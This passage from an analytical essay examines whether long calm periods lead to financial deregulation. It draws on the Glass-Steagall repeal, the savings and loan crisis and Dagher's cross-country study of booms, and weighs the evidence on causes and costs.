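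Congress wanted the separation partly for safety. Senator Glass thought banks should finance trade and that securities business was speculation with depositors' money. A Senate investigation that began before the law passed and continued afterward added accusations of dishonesty. Its chief lawyer, Ferdinand Pecora, examined large banks' securities affiliates, which were companies under the same ownership as the banks. The investigators reported that these affiliates had speculated in their own banks' stock and unloaded securities on depositors who had come to the bank for impartial advice.

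### Had securities business made banks fail?

Later research has given little support to the argument about safety. The best-known evidence comes from a 1986 paper by the economic historian Eugene White on the failures of national banks, which hold federal charters. Michel (2016), in *The Glass–Steagall Act*, a critique of the law for the conservative Heritage Foundation, reports that 26.3 percent of all national banks failed between 1930 and 1933. Of the 62 that had owned a securities affiliate in 1929, four failed, or 6.5 percent.

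The comparison is biased in the affiliates' favor, because the banks that owned them were mostly large and urban, while most of the banks that failed were small and rural. It is still evidence against the idea that the securities business was a main cause of the collapse. Michel also cites a Federal Reserve study of 105 banks that suspended operations in 1931, in which bond losses were the primary cause in six cases and an important contributing cause in four more. Calomiris and Haber (2013), in *Interest Groups and the Glass-Steagall Act*, blame most of the failures on falling farm incomes and land prices, and note that the 1933 law did nothing to limit real estate lending.

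Failure rates can understate trouble because they leave out banks that the government rescued. National City and Chase, then the country's two largest commercial banks, both needed a bailout in December 1933, according to a University of Oxford law blog (2016). Counting them as failures would raise the rate for banks with affiliates only to about 10 percent, but two banks of that size mattered far more than two small ones. The same article argues that both had made unsound loans to their affiliates, to investors who bought securities from the affiliates, and to companies whose securities the affiliates sold.

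The evidence on dishonesty is also mixed. *Is the Glass-Steagall Act Justified?* (Kroszner and Rajan, 1994) compared securities underwritten by commercial banks before 1933 with those underwritten by investment banks. It found no sign that commercial banks had fooled the public into buying worse securities. Investors seem to have allowed for the conflict of interest. However, an average could conceal serious abuses at two very large banks.

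The calm after 1933 doesn't show how much separating commercial and investment banking contributed to safety, because the same law created deposit insurance, which had a more direct effect on runs. Canada never had such a separation and suffered less from bank runs during the Depression. Someone who wanted to end the separation in the 1980s could therefore remember the Depression and still doubt that this part of the law had stopped the runs.

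### How the Federal Reserve let banks back in

Banks began to push hard against the separation of commercial and investment banking in the 1970s, when depositors were moving their money to money market funds and corporate borrowers were turning to commercial paper. The separation applied only within the United States, and Michel reports that by 1988 Citicorp offered investment banking services in more than 35 countries.

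Regulators learned from a defeat in court how to help the banks. In 1971 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let banks offer something very close to a mutual fund. The Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, had written the rule without mentioning Glass-Steagall. The justices described the hazards that had worried Congress, such as a bank lending money or giving bad advice to save its own fund. But they also wrote that courts should give great weight to a regulator's reasonable reading of the law. From then on, regulators attached long legal opinions to their approvals, and courts mostly accepted any reasonable reading, even if it wasn't the best one.

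Section 20 left the most room for interpretation, because Congress had never defined "engaged principally." In an order of April 30, 1987, the Federal Reserve (1987) allowed subsidiaries of Citicorp, J.P. Morgan and Bankers Trust to underwrite commercial paper, certain municipal revenue bonds and securities backed by home mortgages. The banks themselves could not underwrite any of these.

The Federal Reserve first argued that because banks could deal in government bonds directly, the word "securities" in section 20 must mean only ineligible securities. It then interpreted "engaged principally" to cover any substantial activity, decided that 5 to 10 percent of a company's revenue was not substantial, and capped revenue from ineligible securities at 5 percent. A company could thus trade only securities and still not be "engaged principally" in the securities business, as long as at least 95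 percent of its revenue came from eligible securities.

The Federal Reserve raised the cap from 5 percent to 10 percent in 1989 and to 25 percent in December 1996. A subsidiary that earned $95 million a year from government bonds could earn another $5 million from ineligible securities under the 5 percent cap, $10.6 million under the 10 percent cap and $31.7 million under the 25 percent cap. A cap five times as high thus allowed more than six times as much ineligible business. The 25 percent cap also made it practical for banks to buy an established securities firm. Under the 10 percent cap, *Cracking the Glass-Steagall Barriers* (Kwan 1997) explained, they had little choice but to build a securities business from scratch.

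Paul Volcker, in his last months as chairman, voted in the minority when the board split 3–2 in April 1987. His doubts, which accounts of the repeal often mention, were about the law rather than the risk. He and Governor Wayne Angell wrote in their dissent that they supported the new activities as a matter of policy, but did not accept that a company trading only government securities was outside section 20. They warned that the majority's reading would legally allow banks to join with some of the country's principal investment houses, which Congress had not intended. They asked Congress to grant the new powers openly. Volcker left that August, and his successor, Alan Greenspan, favored repeal.

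The Securities Industry Association, whose members did not want banks as competitors, challenged the order. In *Securities Industry Association v. Board of Governors of Federal Reserve System* (1988), the Second Circuit upheld the Federal Reserve's interpretation as a reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, even though the agency had not dealt with an apparent conflict with its own 1936 interpretation of section 32. The court struck down only a separate limit on the subsidiaries' share of each market. It mentioned the saying that those who do not learn from the past will repeat it, but left others to decide whether the saying applied.

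The Federal Reserve's reasoning relied partly on the long calm. Its order found no evidence that banks' underwriting of eligible securities over 50 years had led to serious conflicts of interest or imprudent lending. Banks had earned this good record mainly with government bonds, under a law that kept them out of riskier business. The record was reasonable support for the step taken in 1987, because municipal revenue bonds are much like the bonds that banks already sold, but it was weak support for underwriting corporate bonds and shares, which the Federal Reserve also later allowed.

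The 1987 order came with 20 conditions. Subsidiaries needed their own offices and staff, for example, and their sister banks could not lend customers money to buy securities the subsidiaries were underwriting. The Federal Reserve said it might review these "firewalls" once it had experience with them. In October 1996 it let the banks and subsidiaries share some officers and directors and market each other's services. Kwan, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, wrote that some firewalls had proved too conservative and that a newer law had made others redundant. By then 40 bank groups had such subsidiaries, and two of the ten largest underwriters of American corporate debt belonged to banks.

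### Why Congress took so long

| Year | Federal Reserve | Congress |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Allows 5 percent of revenue from ineligible securities | Blocks new securities powers for banks until March 1988 |
| 1988 | | The Senate votes 94–2 for repeal, but the House never votes |
| 1989 | Raises the cap to 10 percent | |
| 1991 | | Declines to adopt a Treasury plan that included repeal |
| 1995–1996 | Relaxes the firewalls and raises the cap to 25 percent | Another repeal bill fails |
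| 1998 | Approves the merger of Travelers and Citicorp | The House votes 214–213 for repeal, but the bill dies in the Senate |
| 1999 | | Repeals sections 20 and 32 |

The sequence fits Blinder's claim that an industry can influence a regulator more easily than a legislature. The Federal Reserve proposed its 1996 changes just after a repeal bill had failed.

Bills failed largely because financial firms disagreed with one another. Securities firms wanted to keep banks out of underwriting, insurance agents wanted to keep them out of insurance, and many small banks feared large rivals. Opponents of repeal could also invoke the Depression, and securities firms had an obvious commercial reason to do so. The Securities Industry Association's *Public Policy Issues Raised by Bank Securities Activities* defended the separation by appealing to half a century of national policy on keeping the financial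 system sound.

Some warnings came from officials with less to gain. In testimony to Congress on the 1995 bill, the FDIC (1995) accepted that financial markets had changed dramatically since 1933 and that other firms now sold what had once been banking products. But it said that transactions between companies in the same banking group had caused material losses to the deposit insurance funds when the group was under severe stress. Such transactions had never been the only cause of a bank's failure, it added.

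In April 1998, Citicorp and the insurance group Travelers announced a merger worth about $70 billion, which would create Citigroup. Travelers owned a large securities firm, Salomon Smith Barney. The new group could own this firm under the 25 percent cap, although people often describe the merger as a violation of Glass-Steagall that Congress then had to legalize. The main obstacle was the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, which barred bank groups from underwriting most insurance. That law gave a new bank group two years, with possible extensions, to sell businesses it could not keep. The two companies were betting that Congress would change the law before they had to sell.

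On November 4, 1999, the Senate passed the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act by 90 votes to 8 and the House by 362 to 57. President Clinton signed it eight days later. The act let a single holding company own a bank, a securities firm and an insurer without any cap on revenue. The bank still could not underwrite shares or corporate bonds, because section 16 of Glass-Steagall remained in force. Other laws continued to limit how much the bank could lend to its sister companies and on what terms.

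### How much did the long calm matter?

Supporters of the 1999 law mostly talked about competition. Senator Charles Schumer of New York said the law's first purpose was to keep American financial firms competitive, and warned that London or Frankfurt could become the world's financial capital. Clinton said Glass-Steagall no longer suited the economy.

Supporters of repeal also pointed to the distance from the Depression, often in reply to critics. Senator Bob Kerrey of Nebraska called fears of another meltdown like that of 1929 "dramatically overblown." Senator Phil Gramm of Texas, whose name comes first in the repeal law's title, contrasted the faith in government of the 1930s with the faith in freedom that suited a time of prosperity. Senator Byron Dorgan of North Dakota, who opposed repeal, predicted that within ten years Congress would regret having forgotten the lessons of the past.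 Legislators therefore considered the Depression when they voted, and most judged that its lessons no longer applied.

The timing of the votes is better evidence of legislators' motives than their speeches, since a legislator who wants to please a bank will give other reasons in public. The Senate voted overwhelmingly for repeal in 1988, when thrifts and banks were failing in large numbers, and a bill died in 1998, when few were. Calm alone therefore cannot explain why repeal passed in 1999. The industry's interests had changed more clearly, and old opponents of repeal were becoming supporters. Once banks could buy securities firms, the owners of those firms stood to gain from a sale, and Travelers showed that insurers might want to own banks. Officials also had ties to the industry. Robert Rubin, who had backed repeal as Treasury secretary, joined Citigroup in October 1999, although he had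 held similar views for years.

In 1999, legislators still argued over customers' privacy, banks' duty to lend in poorer neighborhoods, and whether the Federal Reserve or the Treasury would oversee the new activities. Few argued about whether the new financial groups might collapse. The long calm probably had its greatest effect here, because it meant that safety no longer decided whether a bill would pass, though it did not create the demand for repeal.

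The years since the Depression had not been uniformly quiet either. Besides the thrift crisis, more than 1,600 banks failed between 1980 and 1994, by Barr's count, and resolving them cost $36 billion. The campaign for repeal began during this trouble. Weak profits gave banks a reason to want new business, and the Congressional Research Service lists financial stress among the causes of the calls for reform. The 1980s therefore do not fit the theory that legislators loosen rules because they have seen no bank failures. The late 1990s fit it better, since banks were profitable again and the failures of a few years earlier seemed to have had little to do with securities.

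### Did repeal cause the crisis of 2008?

Less than ten years after the vote, the United States had its worst financial crisis since the Depression, and many people blamed the repeal. Blinder thinks regulation was far too weak before 2008, but he considers this charge false. He writes that the wall was "close to meaningless" by 1999.

The first failures fit his argument. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers were investment banks that had not joined with large commercial banks, so they were much the kind of firm that the 1933 law had tried to create. Washington Mutual was a thrift that lost money on home loans, and AIG was an insurer. Section 20 had never stopped any of them from taking the risks that ruined them. McDonald (2016), writing for the Cato Institute, which generally opposes financial regulation, adds that the banks that failed did so largely because of losses on real estate loans,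 which Glass-Steagall had always allowed.

Repeal also made parts of the rescue easier. JPMorgan Chase bought Bear Stearns in March 2008, and Bank of America agreed to buy Merrill Lynch in September, the weekend Lehman collapsed. The old section 20 would have hindered both purchases. But they also left the country with even larger financial groups, which is one of the critics' objections to repeal.

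Arthur Wilmarth, a law professor at George Washington University, makes the fullest case against repeal in *Glass-Steagall and the Restoration of Financial Stability* (2022). He argues that universal banks, which combine deposits and securities business, helped inflate unsustainable credit booms in both the 1920s and the 2000s. Both times, they sold risky securities to investors as safe ones, and governments paid to rescue them. On this view, who produced and sold so much bad debt matters more than which firms failed.

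Citigroup is his best example. Its securities business packaged mortgage debt into new securities, and its bank promised to buy about $25 billion of them if investors would not. When the market froze in 2007, the bank had to buy them. The government later put $45 billion of capital into Citigroup and guaranteed about $300 billion of its assets. John Reed, who had led Citicorp into the merger, wrote in 2015 that he and others had been wrong about universal banking.

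Even so, the effect of the 1999 vote is hard to judge. The Federal Reserve had approved Citigroup's ownership of Salomon Smith Barney a year earlier, under section 20 as it then interpreted it. If Congress had done nothing, Citigroup would probably have had to sell its insurance underwriting, but it could have kept the securities business that did so much of the damage, subject to the 25 percent cap. The repeal changed fairly little in the law as it stood in 1998, but it was a large change from section 20 as Volcker read it in 1987, which would not have allowed Citigroup to exist in that form. Blinder's defense of the repeal and Wilmarth's attack on universal banks can both be largely right, because Blinder's argument concerns a single vote and Wilmarth's concerns more than a decade of loosening.

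Strictly separating commercial and investment banking would still have left much of the danger in place. Banks could have made bad mortgages and sold them to unrelated securities firms, as the 1933 law had always allowed, and those firms could still have borrowed too much for too short a time. The separation might have made Citigroup safer, but it would have left Lehman just as exposed.

Barr's criticism avoids this difficulty because it does not depend on the wall between commercial and investment banking. He faults Congress for letting financial groups take on the full range of risks without creating oversight to match. The 1999 law also left investment banks and insurance groups free to compete with banks from outside its framework. The largest investment banks, which the Securities and Exchange Commission oversaw, then increased their leverage and relied heavily on short-term funding.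 They had been outside bank supervision before 1999 too, so the repeal did not create that gap. But when Congress rewrote the rules for the whole industry, it focused on which firms could own each other rather than on how much capital each should hold.

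## How loosened rules deepened the savings and loan crisis

In 1980 about 4,000 federally insured thrifts held $604 billion of assets, mostly home mortgages. More than a thousand failed between 1986 and 1995, and Curry and Shibut estimate in *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* that the crisis cost $153 billion over that period. High interest rates caused the first losses. Congress, regulators and several states then loosened the rules to help thrifts recover, but the looser rules made the later losses much larger.

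### Why rising interest rates ruined thrifts

A thrift's mortgages paid a fixed rate for many years, while its depositors could withdraw their money at any time. Suppose a thrift has $100 of mortgages at 6 percent, funded by $95 of deposits and $5 of capital. If it pays 4 percent on deposits, it earns $6 a year and pays $3.80, which leaves $2.20 for running costs and profit. If the deposit rate rises to 12 percent, it pays $11.40 and loses $5.40 a year, which wipes out its capital within a year even if every borrower pays on time.

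Caps on deposit interest had held down thrifts' interest costs until savers found money market funds. Thrifts as a group lost $4.6 billion in 1981 and $4.1 billion in 1982, according to the FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a chapter of its *History of the Eighties*. Their capital fell from 5.3 percent of assets in 1980 to 0.5 percent in 1982.

Even these figures understate the damage, because thrifts recorded old mortgages at face value. An investor who could earn 12 percent elsewhere would pay far less than face value for a mortgage yielding 6 percent. Akerlof and Romer (1993) point out in *Looting* that the industry's debts exceeded its assets by more than $100 billion at market prices.

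### What the quiet decades left unguarded

In the 45 years before 1980, the federal fund that insured thrift deposits dealt with only 143 failures, at a total cost of $306 million. Its reserves of $6.5 billion were more than 20 times that sum, but only a small fraction of the industry's losses at market prices.

Supervision was also weak. The Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which regulated thrifts, also ran the insurance fund and promoted the industry's growth. Its examiners paid more attention to whether thrifts followed detailed rules than to whether the thrifts were financially sound. Until 1987 the examiners had no authority to classify loans by how likely borrowers were to repay. They reported to Washington, but the 12 regional Home Loan Banks, which the thrifts owned, had the power to act on their findings. In 1984 the average examiner earned $24,775, compared with $32,505 at the FDIC,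 and thrifts regularly hired away the experienced ones.

The FDIC considers this system adequate for traditional home lending, since home loans rarely lost money while house prices kept rising, but the system was unfit for the businesses that thrifts entered next.

### What the new laws and rules allowed

| Date | Who acted | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Congress | Thrifts could make consumer loans and lend more for buying land and building on it. Deposit insurance rose from $40,000 to $100,000 per account. |
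| November 1980 | Bank Board | The capital requirement fell from 5 to 4 percent of insured deposits. |
| September 1981 | Bank Board | Thrifts could spread losses on mortgages they sold over ten years. |
| January 1982 | Bank Board | The capital requirement fell to 3 percent. |
| April 1982 | Bank Board | One person could own a whole thrift. |
| July 1982 | Bank Board | Thrifts could write off goodwill over 40 years instead of ten. |
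| 1982 | Congress | Thrifts could put 5 percent of assets into commercial loans and 30 percent into consumer loans, and lend a building project's full appraised value. |
| January 1983 | California | State-chartered thrifts could invest in real estate without limit. |

The two federal laws were the Depository Institutions Deregulation and Monetary Control Act of 1980 and the Garn–St Germain Act of 1982. The FDIC's *Banking Legislation and Regulation* describes the first mainly as a response to high interest rates and long-running changes in finance, and the second as largely an attempt to rescue thrifts.

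The increase in the deposit insurance limit drew little notice at the time. The Senate had proposed a limit of $50,000, and the FDIC's chairman testified that inflation justified about $60,000. House and Senate negotiators settled on $100,000 in a late-night conference, which the thrifts' trade association called "particularly helpful." Thrifts could now attract large deposits from anywhere in the country, because depositors risked nothing up to that limit.

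New and fast-growing thrifts could hold much less capital than the 3 percent requirement. New thrifts had 20 years to reach it, so in its first year a thrift needed only a twentieth of 3 percent, or 0.15 percent. Owners who put in $2 million could build up $1.3 billion of assets by the end of that year. Older thrifts calculated the requirement on their average deposits over five years. If a thrift's deposits stood at $100 million for four years and then jumped to $500 million, its average was $180 million, so it needed $5.4 million of capital, about 1 percent of its actual deposits.

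Lenient accounting let thrifts meet even these requirements on paper. When a buyer pays more for a firm than its assets minus its debts are worth, the excess is called goodwill. Suppose a healthy thrift took over a failing one that owed depositors $100,000 and held a $100,000 mortgage worth only $80,000. The buyer recorded the $20,000 shortfall as goodwill, which counted as an asset. As the borrower repaid the mortgage in full over about ten years, the buyer could report the $20,000 discount as income, at $2,000 a year. Under the old rule, it also wrote off $2,000 of goodwill a year, which canceled out that income. Under the new rule, it wrote off only $500 a year, which created $1,500 of artificial annual profit. By the end of 1983, goodwill made up two-thirds of the capital that thrifts reported to regulators.

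The change in ownership rules brought new people into the industry. A thrift that issued stock had previously needed at least 400 stockholders, none with more than 10 percent of the stock. After April 1982, a property developer could buy an entire thrift and pay with land instead of cash.

States loosened their rules partly to keep thrifts from switching to federal charters. After many of California's largest thrifts switched, the state lost fees and cut its supervisory staff from 178 in 1978 to 44 in 1983. It then let its remaining thrifts invest with almost no limits. Florida and Texas also passed permissive laws. States collected fees from the thrifts they attracted, while the federal insurance fund covered most of the losses.

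### Why an insolvent thrift gambles

Officials expected interest rates to fall and meant to keep thrifts open until then. This was forbearance, a supervisor's decision to let a firm keep operating even though it is insolvent or breaks the rules. Forbearance is dangerous when depositors are insured, because the owners of an insolvent firm have nothing left to lose.

For example, a thrift with capital of minus 5 could make an investment with an even chance of gaining 20 or losing 30, for an average loss of 5.

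| | Owners receive | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators close the thrift now | 0 | 5 |
| It gambles and gains 20 | 15 | 0 |
| It gambles and loses 30 | 0 | 35 |
| Average if it gambles | 7.5 | 17.5 |

The gamble is worth 7.5 to the owners and adds 12.5 to the insurer's expected loss. The difference of 5 is the money the bad investment wastes.

Thrifts expanded quickly into riskier business. Between 1982 and 1985, their assets grew by 56 percent, more than twice as fast as those of commercial banks. Mortgage loans fell from 78 percent of their assets in 1981 to 56 percent in 1986. Some thrifts bought casinos and windmill farms, but the FDIC attributes most of the later failures to loans for real estate development.

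Insolvent thrifts also hurt their competitors. They offered high rates to keep attracting deposits, so even sound banks in Texas had to pay about half a percentage point more. Commercial banks copied the thrifts' easy loan terms for developers to avoid losing customers.

Distressed banks do not usually gamble, however. Duke University's *How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?* (2020) found that banks in distress during 1985–1994 and 2005–2014 reduced both their leverage and their risk on average. Those banks had stricter supervisors than thrifts did in the early 1980s. Insolvency gives owners a motive to gamble, but they can do so only if regulators let them.

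### When failure itself was profitable

Akerlof and Romer thought that gambling could not explain how badly some thrifts operated. If owners hope that a loan will pay off, they check the borrower's application and keep records, but many thrifts did not even ask borrowers to fill out an application.

They proposed that these owners were looting. Suppose a thrift is truly worth V, and its owner can extract at most M through dividends, salaries and side deals. If M is less than V, the owner does best by running the thrift well. If M is greater, the owner does best by taking M and letting the thrift fail, even if it was solvent to begin with. The owner then wants loans that produce high reported profits now and, unlike a gambler, has no reason to care whether anyone repays them.

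Development loans let a thrift report income before the borrower had paid anything. In an example from the FDIC, a developer wants $1 million for two years at 12 percent interest, with a 4 percent fee. The thrift adds the $240,000 of interest and the $40,000 fee to the loan, then pays itself out of the loan and reports the payments as income. If the deposits behind the loan cost 10 percent a year, or about $200,000 in all, the thrift can report up to $80,000 of profit. At 3 percent, the required capital was only about $30,000. By paying out those profits, the owners could recover more than twice their stake before anyone knew whether the building was worth the money.

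Empire Savings, near Dallas, grew from about $13 million in assets in 1981 to more than $300 million in 1983. Its owners and a group of developers sold land back and forth at rising prices so a friendly appraiser could cite the sales to justify larger loans. Empire also paid finder's fees for new "developers" whose finances looked clean enough to satisfy examiners. It failed in March 1984.

Looting could also mislead honest developers, who took rising land prices as a sign of demand. In Akerlof and Romer's model, if only a tenth of developers judge demand for themselves, looters' purchases raise prices ten times as much as they would if all of them did. This may help explain why Dallas and Fort Worth built about 20 million square feet of offices in 1985 despite a 23 percent vacancy rate. Houston had a similar vacancy rate but built 3.5 million square feet.

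Nobody knows how much looting cost. Akerlof and Romer added up the cost of rescuing depositors at the thrifts where investigators had the strongest evidence of fraud and got $54 billion. They treated this as a rough order of magnitude, since it includes honest losses at those thrifts and leaves out undetected looting.

They also cited Benjamin Esty's finding that 26.8 percent of thrifts with stockholders failed between 1983 and 1988, compared with 8.1 percent of mutual thrifts, which legally belonged to their depositors. Managers of a mutual had little to gain from either gambling or looting. Part of the gap may reflect who chose to buy stock thrifts, and the gap cannot show how much of the damage came from looting and how much from gambling.

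### Why regulators left insolvent thrifts open

| | 1980 | 1982 | 1985 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insured thrifts | 3,993 | 3,287 | 3,246 | 2,949 |
| Insolvent thrifts still open | 43 | 415 | 705 | 508 |
| Assets of insolvent thrifts ($ billion) | 0.4 | 220 | 358 | 297 |
| Industry's net income ($ billion) | 0.8 | −4.1 | 3.7 | −13.4 |
| Insurance fund's reserves ($ billion) | 6.5 | 6.3 | 4.6 | −75.0 |

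These FDIC figures measure thrifts' solvency by their capital, excluding goodwill. They show two waves of losses. High interest rates caused the first, and the industry as a whole became profitable again when rates fell. The second wave was much larger and came from bad loans.

A national commission later estimated that closing the insolvent thrifts in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, four times what the deposit insurance fund had. The Reagan administration opposed spending public money and did not want to alarm people by closing hundreds of thrifts. Many officials believed the losses existed only on paper. They were partly right, since lower interest rates restored much of the value of old mortgages, but they mistakenly let thrifts grow and take new risks while they waited.

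After Empire failed, the Bank Board limited growth and tightened its capital and accounting standards. But it could not act against a thrift until the thrift was insolvent under the Board's own lenient accounting rules. At the end of 1984 only 71 thrifts were insolvent by that measure, while 695 were insolvent when goodwill was not counted as an asset. The industry, the administration and important members of Congress also fought the new restrictions.

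The best-known intervention was on behalf of Charles Keating, whose company owned Lincoln Savings in California. In March 1986, federal examiners began looking into Lincoln's rapid growth, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991). Time's *The Keating Five* reports that Keating had given a total of close to $1.4 million to five senators: Alan Cranston, Dennis DeConcini, John Glenn, John McCain and Donald Riegle.

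The senators met regulators in April 1987 and learned that Lincoln was under criminal investigation. Cranston and DeConcini kept helping Keating until the government seized Lincoln two years later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ethics Panel Says Cranston Broke Rules in Keating Ties* (1991). Most of Cranston's share of Keating's money went to voter registration groups.

The Senate Ethics Committee reprimanded Cranston for linking his fund-raising to his official acts, but found that he had broken no law or specific Senate rule. It criticized the other four less severely. Committee member Warren Rudman said that the committee had not considered whether the pressure changed what regulators did, but his speech, reprinted in the Los Angeles Times' *Excerpts* (1991), describes events that suggest it may have. In the summer of 1987 Cranston called the Bank Board's new chairman to urge a prompt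 decision on Lincoln. In early September the chairman postponed a planned visit by examiners and moved the matter to Washington.

By Akerlof and Romer's figures, the failure of Lincoln Savings cost about $2.8 billion, less than 2 percent of the crisis's total cost. The industry's broader campaign against refilling the insurance fund probably did more harm. The fund was insolvent by the end of 1986, but in 1987 Congress authorized less than $11 billion for it, far too little to close the remaining insolvent thrifts.

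### The 1989 reform and the final bill

In August 1989 Congress passed the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act. The law abolished the Bank Board and its insurance fund, put the FDIC in charge of insuring thrifts, raised capital standards, and phased out the use of goodwill as capital. It also created the Resolution Trust Corporation, which took over 747 failed thrifts by 1995.

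Tightening the accounting rules again was harder than loosening them had been. Regulators had promised buyers of failing thrifts that goodwill would count as capital, and in 1996 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had broken its contracts with some of them by tightening the rules. By July 2000, 141 buyers had sued for compensation.

Estimates of the cost of the crisis vary mainly because they cover different things. Barr takes his figure of $160 billion from the FDIC's history, which relied on a 1996 government audit and put the taxpayers' share at $132 billion. Curry and Shibut later estimated the cost at $152.9 billion, of which taxpayers paid $123.8 billion and the thrift industry paid $29.1 billion. By then, the government had sold most of the failed thrifts' assets, often for more than it had expected. Ely's *Savings and Loan Crisis* gives nearly the same split for the end of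 2004.

Some published estimates of the crisis's cost reached $500 billion. Many of the high estimates included decades of interest on the money the government borrowed. Curry and Shibut compare this to saying that a $100,000 house cost more than $300,000 because the buyer paid interest on a 30-year mortgage.

Barr's estimate that the cost was about 5 percent of the country's annual output at the time is too high. He compares the cost with output in late 1982, but the government spent most of the money after 1988, when the economy was much larger.

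The $25 billion estimate for early 1983 is not directly comparable with the final bill, because unpaid debt grows with interest. Akerlof and Romer allowed for this when they estimated what the crisis would have cost if all thrifts had behaved like the mutuals after 1982. They put that cost at just under $60 billion in 1993 dollars, compared with an actual cost of about $140 billion. If the mutuals are a fair comparison, more than half of the bill came from what other thrifts did after the rules changed.

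### Did a long calm cause the loosening?

The Bank Board first cut capital requirements in November 1980, when interest rates were already squeezing thrifts. It made its most important accounting changes in 1981 and 1982, the industry's two years of heavy losses. The looser rules contributed to the real estate boom that followed. Barr presents the crisis as an example of rules weakening during a boom, which does not fit this timing well. He himself notes that Congress loosened the rules further once the thrifts' weakness became clear.

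Complacency better explains the state of the industry in 1980. After decades with few failures, thrifts had little protection against a rise in interest rates, and their regulator had a small fund and poorly paid examiners. Before the crisis, government studies in 1971 and 1975 had recommended removing the caps on deposit rates and giving thrifts new powers, but Congress did not act while thrifts were healthy. When it did act, it left out the stronger supervision and deposit insurance reform that reformers had recommended alongside these changes.

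Like thrifts, mutual savings banks funded long mortgages with short-term deposits, and the same rise in rates hurt them after the same decades of stability. But the FDIC insured them, and it had the money to close the worst cases. It let others stay open but limited what they could do. Between 1981 and 1986 it spent about $7 billion on the savings banks. They had a quarter of the thrifts' assets, so Akerlof and Romer calculated that the same approach would have cost about $28 billion for thrifts.

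That figure leaves out savings banks that failed after 1986, some because of poor investments, though the FDIC says those losses were small compared with the thrifts'. The comparison suggests that the response to the crisis mattered more than the stable years before it. The officials who loosened the rules for thrifts knew the industry was in trouble, but they lacked the money to close insolvent thrifts, and looser rules let them put off asking taxpayers for it.

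## What the historical record shows about booms, rules and crises

Congress and the thrift regulators loosened rules during a slump, and the looser rules made the later losses much larger. The case therefore counts against the claim that good times lead governments to loosen rules, but supports the separate claim that looser rules lead to crises. It covers only one industry in one country, so it cannot settle either claim.

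In *Regulatory Cycles: Revisiting the Political Economy of Financial Crises*, a working paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Jihad Dagher (2018) compared ten booms and busts between 1720 and 2008. Dagher also helped build the model of politicians trying to look competent. The oldest rule in the paper, Britain's Bubble Act, lasted for generations before legislators repealed it at the height of a boom, much like Glass-Steagall.

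### The Bubble Act, 1720 to 1825

The South Sea Company was a British company founded in 1711 to trade with South America, but it mostly handled government debt. In 1720 it bribed politicians and won the right to convert much of the national debt into its own shares. The share price rose from £120 in January to about £550 in early June.

Many new companies were selling shares to the same excited public, and the South Sea Company feared they would draw investors away. It pushed for the Bubble Act, which Parliament passed that June. The act required new joint-stock companies (businesses owned by shareholders) to get Parliament's approval. The government then prosecuted three of the new companies, and the prosecutions started a panic that brought down South Sea shares along with the rest.

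Parliament passed the act before the crash, to help the company at the center of the bubble, so it was not a response to the crash. Dagher sees the backlash in Parliament's later actions. Parliament kept the act for a century after its sponsors were disgraced and also restricted several kinds of speculative trading.

The next great boom began in 1822. Investors bought the bonds of newly independent Latin American states and shares in mining companies, and the Scottish adventurer Gregor MacGregor raised £600,000 for a country he had made up. Some legislators called for stricter enforcement of the Bubble Act. Members of Parliament with stakes in the new companies resisted, and in June 1825 Parliament repealed the act instead. The historian Ron Harris, on whose research Dagher relies, traced the repeal mainly to private interests. A panic followed in late 1825, and close to 10 percent of English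 banks had failed by the end of 1826.

This is good evidence that a boom can lead to the repeal of an old rule, but poor evidence that the repeal caused the crisis. The boom had begun three years earlier, and Latin American bond prices were already falling while the bill was in Parliament. Historians also dispute whether the act still held many companies back.

Parliament responded to the crisis partly by loosening the rules again. In 1826 it allowed banks with more than six partners to open, as long as they were more than 65 miles from London. The drafters thought larger banks with more capital would survive runs better.

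### Ten booms and busts

Dagher started from a list of the ten greatest financial bubbles compiled by the economic historians Charles Kindleberger and Robert Aliber. He left out the Dutch tulip mania, the French Mississippi Bubble and a government debt crisis. He separated the bubbles of the 2000s, which the list had grouped together, and kept those in Ireland, Spain and the United States. He then added Britain's crisis of 1825, partly to include two successive crises from one country other than the United States.

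Dagher called a policy pro-cyclical if it encouraged credit and asset prices to grow during a boom or restricted credit during a bust. Supervision was pro-cyclical if it weakened in the boom and became stricter afterwards. The definition covers subsidies for home buyers as well as looser rules, and it leaves open whether a change was wise. Dagher had no common measure of strictness, so he judged each episode from what other scholars had written. Most of them knew how the episode had ended and were looking for what had gone wrong.

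| Boom | Examples of loosening or encouragement | When |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1720 | Parliament lets the South Sea Company set its own terms for converting government debt | During the boom |
| Britain, 1822–1825 | Parliament repeals the Bubble Act | Near the end |
| United States, 1920s | Congress lets national banks make real estate loans (1916), then longer ones (1927) | Before and during |
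| Japan, late 1980s | The government frees capital markets, and bank examinations become rare | Before and during |
| Sweden, late 1980s | The authorities remove ceilings on lending and interest rates | Before |
| South Korea, 1994–1996 | The government frees short-term foreign borrowing and the commercial paper market | Before and during |
| United States, late 1990s | Congress makes it harder for investors to sue for fraud (1995, 1998) | During |
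| Ireland, to 2007 | A new regulator relies on broad principles (2003) | During |
| United States, 2000s | Congress exempts private derivatives (2000), and a federal regulator overrides state lending laws (2004) | Before and during |
| Spain, to 2008 | Savings banks may expand across regions (1988), and regions gain control of land use (1997) | Before |

The last column matters because a boom cannot cause loosening that came before it. Japan wrote strict bank rules after a series of crises in the early twentieth century and kept them until the 1970s. It began to relax them when budget deficits forced the government to sell more bonds. Sweden also loosened its rules when its government had deficits to finance. South Korea did so in response to a slowdown, after annual growth had dropped from 8 or 9 percent to just over 5 percent. In all three countries, fiscal or economic trouble led to loosening,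 and a boom followed.

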